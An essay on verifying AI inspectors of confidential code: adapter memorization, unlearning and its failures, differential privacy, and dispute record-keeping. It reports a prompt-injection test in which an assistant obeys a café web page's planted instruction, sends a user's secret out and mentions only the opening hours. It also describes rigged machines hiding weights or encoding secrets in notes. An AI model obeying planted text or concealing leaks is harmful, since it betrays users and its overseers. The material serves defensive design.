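An inspector that only reads the host's code doesn't need to change its weights. The code goes into the context and the cache, so the weights should still match the approved version exactly after the verdict. Both sides can check this by hashing the weights before and after the inspection.

As with the software check in TRIS, the host should pick a new random number after the verdict and have the machine hash it together with the weights. If the result matches the host's own calculation, the machine still has an exact copy of the approved weights.

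A rigged machine could keep the approved weights on its disk for the test and an altered copy somewhere else. It could also store the results of fine-tuning in a small additional file, called an adapter. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains, training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the hashes would still match.

The weights also can't replace the random data in a proof of secure erasure, because a machine could probably compress them. Shrinking the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B by 0.0003 percent would free enough space for the imagined codebase.

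### How much an adapter can hold

The parties might decide to fine-tune the inspector on the host's code. A developer's codebase is full of in-house tools that aren't in a general model's training data, so an inspector trained on the code might miss less. But training puts the secret into the inspector's weights, a file that people normally keep.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model and produces a new file as large as the old one. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), instead adds a small correction to each of the model's weight matrices:

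W′ = W + γBA.

W is the original matrix, which stays fixed, and γ is a constant. Training changes only A and B, two long, thin matrices. If W turns *d*₁ numbers into *d*₂ numbers, A and B together have *r* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) parameters, where the rank *r* sets the size of the adapter. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, so LoRA would probably be enough for one codebase.

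For Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, the values of *d*₁ + *d*₂ add up to 81,920 in each of 32 layers. A rank-16 adapter therefore has

16 × 81,920 × 32 ≈ 42 million parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the adapter could hold

42 million × 3.6 / 8 ≈ 19 megabytes,

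or 47 copies of the imagined codebase.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from small models that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch, so it may not carry over to adapters. They trained the models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. A sequence of 64 tokens, each picked from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions let a compression program shrink the sequence to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

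Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a very small model, and 2.0 to 2.5 on two models from the Qwen2.5 family. The stored amount was still rising when they stopped training, so the true limits are higher. Capacity also varies between whole models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another set of transformers.

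| Bits per parameter | Where the figure comes from | What 42 million parameters could hold | Copies of the codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, whole models | 4 MB | 10 |
| 2.0 | Tan and colleagues, smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 MB | 26 |
| 3.4 | Tan and colleagues, rank-16 adapter on a very small model | 18 MB | 45 |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, whole models | 19 MB | 47 |
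| 16 | Full size of the file with 2-byte numbers | 84 MB | 210 |

The last row applies to a rigged machine, which can skip training and write the code straight into the file. Even a rank-1 adapter for the same model, with 2.6 million parameters, could hold about 650 kilobytes at 2 bits per parameter, which is more than the whole codebase.

Ordinary training uses only part of this capacity. Tan and colleagues also hid random eight-digit numbers, worth about 26 bits each, among 2,000 training questions and trained the adapter on the set three times. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A password that recurs throughout a codebase would therefore be at greater risk than a line that occurs once.

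### Going back to the original weights

After the verdict, the parties can delete the trained copy and return to the approved weights. Both sides recorded a hash of those weights before the host handed over any code, so a file that still matches it cannot contain anything from the inspection. The host can therefore check the file without working out what the weights contain. The parties still have to wipe or destroy the memory that held the trained copy.

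*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) uses the same idea for personal assistants. Each user's information stays in a separate folder containing an adapter and a few other files, and never enters the shared model. Deleting the folder is enough to forget the user.

The alternative is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is very expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights. This produces new weights that neither side has seen before, so the host needs evidence that they no longer contain its code.

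### Early attempts to verify unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a model's weights alone cannot prove that data was erased. They considered a company that claims to have retrained its model without a certain item and offers its training log as proof. The log lists the weights after every step and the batch of data used. A checker repeats the steps and accepts the log if every result is within a small tolerance of the recorded weights.

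Each training step averages over many items, so two different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. A dishonest company can therefore keep the old model and rewrite the log, replacing each batch that contains the unwanted item with another that has nearly the same effect.

Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For batches of 1,000 images, they found replacements that reproduced the recorded weights with an error of about one millionth. Even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the roughly 60,000 training images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth. They concluded that an outsider can audit only the claim that the company ran a particular unlearning algorithm.

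Forging such a log for an inspector should be much harder, because 100,000 tokens of unpublished code probably have few close matches in the training data, while a single handwritten digit has many. The host also cares more about whether anyone can extract its code from the weights than about how the weights were produced, and neither the weights nor a log would prove that extraction is impossible.

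Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, also attacked a second kind of test, in which the data's owner plants images with a small pattern and a wrong label, asks the company to delete them, and checks whether the pattern still triggers the wrong answer. One attack retrained the model but replaced each deleted image with the most similar remaining one. It passed the log check with no error and the planted-image test with a probability of at least 99.7 percent, almost the same as for honest retraining.

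However, this attack preserved little of what the model had learned from the images it was supposed to forget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the original model scored 100 on those images. An honestly retrained model scored 83.6, and the deceptive one scored between 82.4 and 83.8, depending on how the replacements were chosen. A second attack, which altered the old log, kept the score at 100, but the planted images exposed it almost every time. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the tests than on how much a model that passes both has forgotten.

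Unlearning in language models can be undone more simply, by rounding the model's weights to fewer bits. Developers often do this to save memory, and it is called quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on models that had been made to unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits.

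Rounding to *N* bits replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.432 to 0.427. With 4 bits the step Δ is 0.1, so both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Unlearning methods keep changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so coarse rounding can bring back something close to the model before unlearning. An inspecting party that took an "unlearned" inspector home could round its weights in minutes, without any knowledge of the host's code.

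### What has changed since

Researchers have since made unlearning much more resistant to rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning through adapters. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of unlearned material after rounding to 8 or 4 bits. In a test in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model that had unlearned a set of texts scored 0.87 on a measure of memorized text after rounding to 4 bits, compared with 94.02 for a rounded model that had unlearned nothing. On another measure, rounding raised the first model's score from 19.4 to 28.8, but a model retrained without the texts scored even higher.

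Some methods still have this problem. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven earlier methods and found that the one that forgot best also had the worst recovery, an 18.9-fold increase after rounding to 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also found recovery with older methods, and reduced it by steering the weights toward values where small changes make little difference. All of these defenses were designed against an attack that their designers already knew about, and a state could try other attacks.

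Verification has also improved. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides the earlier tests into tests of a model's behavior and tests of its parameters. Newer tests examine the model's internal states while it processes the data it should have forgotten.

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) compared these states in an unlearned model and in one retrained without the data. If unlearning has worked, the two models' states should match as closely on the forgotten records as on the others. Four unlearning methods passed the usual tests of the models' answers, but the comparison revealed significant traces in 10 of 12 combinations of method and amount of deleted data. The traces were small, and the main experiments used small networks trained on tables of data.

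In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack and a defense. The attack fakes the model's answers but leaves its internal states alone. To fake the deletion of a whole category of images, it retrains only the final layer. To fake the deletion of individual images, it uses a filter that recognizes them and returns answers taken from images the model never trained on. This fooled tests of the answers about 97 percent of the time.

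The defense runs the same images through both the original model and the supposedly unlearned one and measures four kinds of internal change, such as whether an image still has the same neighbors. It then compares the changes for images the model should have forgotten with those for similar images it should remember. A model passes only if at least two of the four measures show a larger change for the forgotten images than chance would explain. The test was right 98.9 percent of the time for whole categories and 94.9 percent for individual images, and it rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes.

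This is a large advance on the tests of 2021 and 2024, but the main experiments used image classifiers, and a change around the forgotten images does not show that they are unrecoverable. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the computer reports the model's internal states truthfully, and a host could not rely on that on a rival's machine. If both sides hold the inspector's original weights, a hash is much clearer evidence than a test that is wrong about one time in 20.

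### Keeping lessons for the next inspection

Returning to the original weights also erases everything the inspector has learned about inspecting. If it kept those lessons, an inspector that found a hidden switch in an unusual settings file at one site could check similar files first at the next. It could also stop raising false alarms about a suspicious-looking routine that it had learned was harmless. The models in *SciCoQA* missed more than half of the known mismatches, so inspectors have plenty to learn.

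An adapter is far too wide a channel for such lessons, since one with 42 million parameters could carry about 150 million bits, compared with one bit for a verdict. If the inspecting party takes the adapter home, containment fails. If the inspector is then used in another state, that state will want to vet it first, and could then extract the first host's code. Schlegel and Sun value forgetting partly because it lets a party share information for a single use, and keeping the inspector's lessons removes that benefit.

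It is also hard to remove what an inspector has learned. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) studies robots that learn from data they collect themselves. Its standard for complete deletion is a model that never saw the deleted data or any data a robot collected while the deleted data influenced its behavior. If a host withdrew its code after ten inspections, the parties might by that standard also have to discard what the inspector learned in the later ones, because the code had influenced where it looked.

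To let out less, the parties could write 64 general lessons in advance, such as "check the settings files for switches", and let the inspector choose one. The choice releases at most log₂(64) = 6 bits. A free-form note of 500 characters would be more useful, and the host could read it before it left the room. But at 8 bits per character, a rigged inspector could hide up to 4,000 bits in the wording, enough for fifteen 256-bit encryption keys.

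Reinforcement learning looks like another way to limit the leak, because the model tries an answer and learns only from a score. Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt supplies about one bit, whereas example texts supply information with every token. Experiments by Tan and colleagues partly support this. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples stored 92 percent of the information in planted two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely guessed them.

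For an inspector, though, the secret is in the text it reads, and its weight changes depend on both that text and the score. Tan and colleagues put their secrets only in the answers, so their experiment does not test this. They also found that reinforcement learning does store answers that the model often produces itself. An inspector that quotes the host's code while it works could be rewarded for the quotations.

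A safer option is to train the inspector between inspections on practice codebases in which both sides have planted violations. The inspector would miss some tricks that occur only in real code. But no secrets would enter its weights, and both sides could approve and hash each new version.

### Could differential privacy limit the leak?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a calculation depends very little on any one record. Suppose that two datasets, *D* and *D*′, differ in one record. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of possible results,

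P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

A smaller ε means more privacy. If one record is an entire inspection and ε is 1, the lessons can make any guess about the host's code at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as before. An inspecting party that gave even odds that the host used a certain technique could become at most 73 percent sure. It would gain at most log₂(e) ≈ 1.44 bits of information, only slightly more than the verdict itself can carry.

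The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Ordinary training tools protect single examples, such as one line of code. If the codebase has 10,000 lines and ε is 1 for each line, the guarantee for the whole codebase has an ε of 10,000, which is worthless. The losses also add up across inspections. After 20 inspections of the same host with an ε of 1 each, the lessons could make a guess up to e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as likely.

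Protecting whole inspections takes a lot of noise because there are so few of them. With an ε of 1, a standard method for reporting how many inspections involved a certain trick adds random noise that changes the count by 1 on average. That would be acceptable for 20 inspections. But if the parties counted 50 tricks under the same total ε, the average error in each count would be 50, more than the number of inspections. Training an adapter with this kind of protection would mean limiting each inspection's influence on the weights and then adding noise. With so few inspections, the noise would probably obscure what the adapter was supposed to learn.

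The guarantee also depends on the machine adding enough noise during training and keeping that noise secret. Nobody can tell from an adapter whether enough was added, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. Thudi and colleagues point out that even with a mathematical guarantee of this kind, someone must still verify that the owner ran the approved algorithm. The host could contribute a random number to the noise, as it could for an encryption key, but a rigged machine might keep a copy.

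Differential privacy is therefore better suited to a few simple statistics from many inspections than to a trained inspector. With 200 inspections and five tricks to count, each count would be off by 5 on average, so the parties could learn roughly how common each trick was.

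## Keeping records for disputes when the inspector is supposed to forget

If an AI inspector erases everything once it gives its verdict, the inspecting party can't support an accusation and the host can't disprove one. Rival states have never used AI inspectors, so they haven't had this dispute, but a lawsuit over OpenAI's training data has raised many of the same problems, with lawyers and hired experts as the inspectors.

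### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and the New York Daily News and other publishers brought similar cases. To find out which articles OpenAI had used, the publishers had to search several hundred terabytes of text. OpenAI said this was too much to hand over, so it let the publishers search the text on equipment that OpenAI had set up.

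According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the court allowed ChatGPT's source code to be examined only in a secure room with no internet connection. For the training data, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines, which they accessed through firewalls and a private network connection. OpenAI decided which search programs to install. The judge called this arrangement a sandbox, a word OpenAI rejected.

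Authors suing OpenAI in California accepted stricter rules for the training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a judge approved a secure room with an isolated computer. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the room was in OpenAI's San Francisco office, and that visitors had to show identification, sign a log and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy any training data into them. A press report quoted in *Open AI to show its work* adds that phones and cameras had to stay outside, and that OpenAI's representatives would watch the lawyers copy their notes onto another device at the end of each day.

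These rules let out far more information than a verdict would. A 3,000-character page of notes can carry up to 24,000 bits, and the reviewers also leave with whatever they remember. Nobody can wipe a lawyer's memory, so the nondisclosure agreement penalizes lawyers for using what they learned. That works when one court has power over everyone involved, which is rarely true of rival states.

### The erased search results

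By November 1, 2024, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and found millions of the publishers' works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI replied that their own badly written searches had overloaded the system.

On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of the two machines. MediaPost reports that the publishers' lawyers told the judge they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. By then they had spent more than 150 further hours on the search, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*.

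OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the original folder structure and file names. The publishers said that without these they could not use the recovered data to show where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI said that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that the change had affected a drive meant only as a temporary cache.

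Both accounts could be true. The training data survived, so the publishers could search it again. But they had lost their own work, which was on a machine the host controlled, and they depended on the host's engineers to explain what had happened.

An AI inspection could run into the same problem. The inspecting party could not take a backup home, because the inspector's notes would quote the host's code. Both sides could take home a hash of the notes, which would expose any later change but could not restore lost notes. Each finding should also include the line number and the hash of the file it came from, since a quotation is weak evidence if nobody can show its source.

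### When a dispute stops deletion

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs. In May 2025, an order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) directed OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy standards, but had to comply. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the parties' agreement to end the duty to keep new logs. OpenAI gives the end date as September 26, 2025.

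This shows that a dispute can override a promise to delete data, even when the data belongs to people outside the dispute. A host's logs may also contain its customers' data, so an inspection agreement should state whether a dispute suspends erasure, and for how long.

The argument over evidence continued in July 2026, when the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the judge to penalize OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). They accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers relied on the recent testimony of an OpenAI employee. OpenAI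 has denied wrongdoing in the case.

If the allegation about the tools is true, the publishers spent weeks on slow searches that the host could have run itself. An inspecting party that sees only what the host's equipment shows it may be unable to discover this. The publishers could at least question an employee under oath.

### Appeals inside the enclave

Auditor-in-a-Box, the 2026 prototype that runs an open language model in an enclave, is an attempt to settle such disputes without showing anyone the raw data. A session goes roughly as follows:

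1. One party drafts a plan and the other edits it. The plan contains the exact instructions for the model, any Python code, and the form of the output. Both parties sign it.
2. Each party checks the enclave's attestation and sends in its data, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
3. An input filter checks that the question fits the agreed purpose. If it doesn't, nothing runs.
4. The model answers the question.
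5. An output filter checks whether the plan allows the answer. If it doesn't, the enclave withholds the whole answer.
6. A ledger that accepts only new entries records the signatures, the outcome of each stage and any appeals, but no questions or raw data.

In the developers' example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them is about work. The enclave releases only the totals.

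The developers also propose encrypting stored logs with a key that only the enclave holds. The chip seals this key so that only the same software on the same chip can recover it after a restart. The enclave decrypts the logs only to answer questions that fit a signed plan.

This protects the logs from both sides but makes it easier to lose access to them. If the chip breaks, nobody can decrypt the logs. A security update would also change the software's measurement, so the updated enclave could not recover the key unless the old enclave had first passed it on. The parties might then have to choose between fixing a flaw and keeping their evidence.

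The appeals process is based on the idea that some evidence usually exists to clear a falsely accused party. The accused has a limited time to submit it, in one of two forms. It can make a small change to the data that removes the cause of the alarm, such as correcting a typing error, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question. For instance, if the model has mistaken an internal product's name for a public figure's, the question could ask what the name refers to. The enclave judges both kinds of appeal under instructions that both parties have signed.

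The first kind is risky for source code because a guilty host could remove the violation and call it a small correction. It could be safe if the host can change only things that don't affect how the program runs. For example, if the host says a misleading comment caused the alarm, it could delete the comment, and an ordinary program could confirm that nothing else changed.

Suppose the inspector reports a switch that skips the safety tests, and the host says the switch belongs to a debugging tool that never runs during training. A second, more useful question is whether any training program calls that tool, which the enclave could check. The check only works if the host has submitted all the relevant code, since a missing program could be the one that calls the tool.

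A dishonest host could also keep appealing until the model makes a mistake. If each unjustified appeal has a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* appeals succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

That is about 14 percent for three appeals and 64 percent for 20. The ledger therefore records failed appeals as well as successful ones, so a long series of attempts would be visible, though a fixed limit on appeals would be safer. The model is open, so the host can also rehearse on its own copy. To make this harder, the developers suggest that the parties approve several models and let the enclave pick one at random.

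The ledger's short summary of each successful appeal can also leak a little. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry

5 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 66 bits.

If the model had to choose from 16 prepared reasons instead, the summary could carry only 4 bits.

The developers say the prototype is unfinished. The demonstration is not secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see the data of each. The system does not save plans or data, so they may disappear if the enclave restarts. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has attacked it yet. The developers also accept that enclaves have side channels, and that an arrangement between the United States and China would need much more careful thought about hardware and software.

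The appeals process also lets an accused host challenge a false alarm but gives an inspecting party no way to challenge a false "compliant". The developers argue that easy appeals let them make the inspector more sensitive, so it should miss fewer violations. Between rival states, though, every false alarm could become a diplomatic incident before anyone hears the appeal.

### Recording each disclosure before it happens

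An accused host may also need to know exactly what the inspector told the other side. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that records every disclosure before it happens. CORDE is designed for AI assistants that handle private data in an enclave but sometimes have to contact outside services.

Before sending any data out, the assistant's software writes a declaration containing the exact data, the recipient and the reason. A ledger in a separate enclave stores the declaration and confirms that it has done so. The software sends the data only after it receives this confirmation.

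The ledger numbers each user's declarations in order, starting from 1. When a user asks for the list, the ledger signs the latest number together with a fresh random number from the user. If the latest number is 40, the user checks that all 40 declarations are there, so the operator cannot remove one without leaving a gap. The operator also cannot pass off last month's list as today's, because the old signature contains a different random number. The ledger has a permanent signing key, which the user checks before sending any data, so the operator cannot write to one ledger and show the user another.

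Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with a planted instruction. A user gave an assistant a made-up secret and told it not to share it, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The assistant followed that instruction and told the user only the opening hours, but the ledger showed the full request, including the secret.

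A second AI agent then investigated inside the enclave. It read the saved conversation, identified the web page as the cause and wrote a report for the operator that left out the secret. A similar agent could help when the three computers in a sealed room disagree, since a human investigator would have to look at the secrets in their memory. However, the report could be up to 150 words long. With the same 10,000-word vocabulary, it could carry about 2,000 bits, so the host should read any such report before it leaves the room.

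The delay was small in tests of 723 tasks, such as using imitation shopping and music services, on an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. The average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 percent. All 13,402 requests that the outside services received matched a declaration. The assistant completed only 13 percent of the tasks, but it did equally well without the declarations.

CORDE records leaks but does not prevent them. That may be enough to deter a company whose customers would leave if they found out about a leak, but a state might accept being caught in exchange for a rival's training methods. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator avoids cheating that users can detect, and they do not analyze timing or flaws in the chip.

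An inspection would therefore need CORDE's record as well as strict containment. The record would give the host a list of every answer that left through the approved channel, and the inspecting party could use it to prove which verdict it had received. The list would contain only verdicts, without explanations, so it would hold almost no secrets, but the parties would still need the code to settle whether a verdict was right.

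The records can also become unavailable. Shiina and colleagues used three ledger computers so that the other two could continue if one failed. If too many fail at once, the keys are lost and CORDE cannot restore the old ledger. An operator can also withhold the stored records. The user then gets an error instead of an incomplete list that looks complete, but may not be able to tell whether the failure was accidental.

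### Three policies for one disputed verdict

Suppose an AI inspector has read the imagined 400-kilobyte codebase and returned "not compliant" because of the switch that skips the safety tests. The host says the switch belongs to a debugging tool. By the time the two sides start arguing, the host's programmers have changed the code many times.

Under one arrangement, the machine wipes itself immediately after the inspection, the parties keep only the signed verdict, and the host has no duty to keep the version of the code that the inspector read. The inspecting party can prove that the inspector returned "not compliant", but not why. The host can offer its current code for a new inspection, but a clean result would not show what the old code contained, so no one can confirm or refute the accusation.

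This policy suits inspections that the parties can repeat cheaply and often, where a single verdict has few consequences. If a "not compliant" verdict leads only to another inspection the next day, the parties may not need to settle what happened the first time.

**Keep encrypted records until an appeal period ends.** The record would contain the code, the inspector's notes, the questions and all the settings. The parties have to decide who holds the key. In Agentic Witnessing, only the host can open the encrypted log, and Auditor-in-a-Box leaves the key with the enclave. A third option is to split the key *K* into two shares,

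*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂,

where ⊕ again combines them bit by bit. The machine picks *K*₁ at random, calculates *K*₂ to match and gives one share to each party. Neither share alone reveals anything about *K*. Both parties can keep a copy of the encrypted record, so neither can destroy the evidence by deleting the file. They can also exchange hashes of their shares, so that nobody can hand in a false one later.

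When the appeal period ends, the host destroys its share of the key. If no other copy of the key exists, the record becomes unreadable, even if the inspecting party keeps the file. A rigged machine could still have saved the whole key, which is a general weakness of key destruction.

With 20 inspections a year and a 90-day appeal period, about five records would exist at any time. But about 20 months after the engineers erased the publishers' search results, the publishers were still fighting with OpenAI over evidence. The parties would need a way to extend the appeal period for a disputed verdict, with a final limit so that the inspecting party couldn't keep a record indefinitely by inventing new objections.

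**The inspecting party can leave with only a hash of the inspected code while the host keeps the original.** The host promises to keep that exact version for an agreed time. If a dispute arises, the host produces the files and both sides check them against the hash. They can then repeat the inspection in a sealed room. If they recorded all the settings, the inspector should give the same answer, and it can also answer new questions about the switch.

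The host could show a human investigator only the disputed lines. It would first hash every line separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash remained. For a codebase of 10,000 lines, this takes 14 rounds. The host could later prove that a line was part of the inspected code by revealing only that line and 14 hashes.

Each line needs its own random number *r*, so that its hash is

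H(*r* ‖ line).

Without a random number added to each line before hashing, the inspecting party could guess short lines. If a settings file said either "skip_tests = true" or "skip_tests = false", anyone could hash both versions and see which one matched the recorded hash. The host has to store the random numbers with the code, because it couldn't prove what a line said without them.

| | Erase at once | Encrypted records | Hashes and the host's originals |
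|---|---|---|---|
| What remains | The signed verdict | The verdict and a locked copy of the inspection | The verdict, the hashes and the host's own files |
| What the inspecting party can prove | That the inspector gave this verdict | What the inspector read and why it objected, once both sides unlock the record | The same, if the host produces the files and the parties repeat the run |
| What the host can prove | At most that its current code complies | That the inspector misread the code | That the inspector misread the code, possibly by showing only a few lines |
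| If the host loses or withholds the originals | The verdict stays unexplained | The parties can use the record, unless the host also withholds its share of the key | Nobody can check the verdict |
| Main danger for the host | A false accusation that it cannot rebut | A copy of its code that outlives the inspection | A penalty for losing files by accident |

The third policy is probably the best default for source code, because it creates no new copy of the secret outside the host's control. The host already has the original files, and a repeat run can recreate the inspector's notes. Its weakness is that the inspecting party depends on the host to produce the files.

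An outsider usually cannot tell lost files from withheld ones, so the agreement should treat them alike. Let *V* be the penalty for a proven violation, *c* the chance that a second look at the files would confirm it, and *M* the penalty for missing files. A guilty host that cares only about the expected penalty will produce the files if

*M* ≥ *c* × *V*.

If a second look would almost certainly confirm the violation, the penalty for missing files has to be nearly as severe as the penalty for the violation. Otherwise, a guilty host is better off losing the files. Cankaya's sealed room is similarly strict, and a host fails the audit if it cannot produce a record that matches its hash.

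An honest host can protect itself against loss by keeping three copies of the files and their random numbers in separate places. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Storing three copies of 400 kilobytes of code costs almost nothing. Copying the hundreds of terabytes that OpenAI's opponents had to search would be harder, so the parties in a case like that might keep only the files that the inspector opened.

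The inspecting party needs to keep its originals too. The host cannot repeat the inspection without the exact questions, and an inspecting party with a weak case could claim to have lost them. It should give the host a hash of its questions before the inspection, again with a random number, and reveal the questions inside the sealed room if a dispute arises. If it can't produce them, the accusation should lapse.

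Keeping the originals also lets the inspecting party challenge a verdict of "compliant", because later inspectors may find violations that today's would miss. A host that must keep the inspected code for five years has to fool today's inspector and every better one that appears in that time, whereas with immediate erasure it only has to fool the inspector once.
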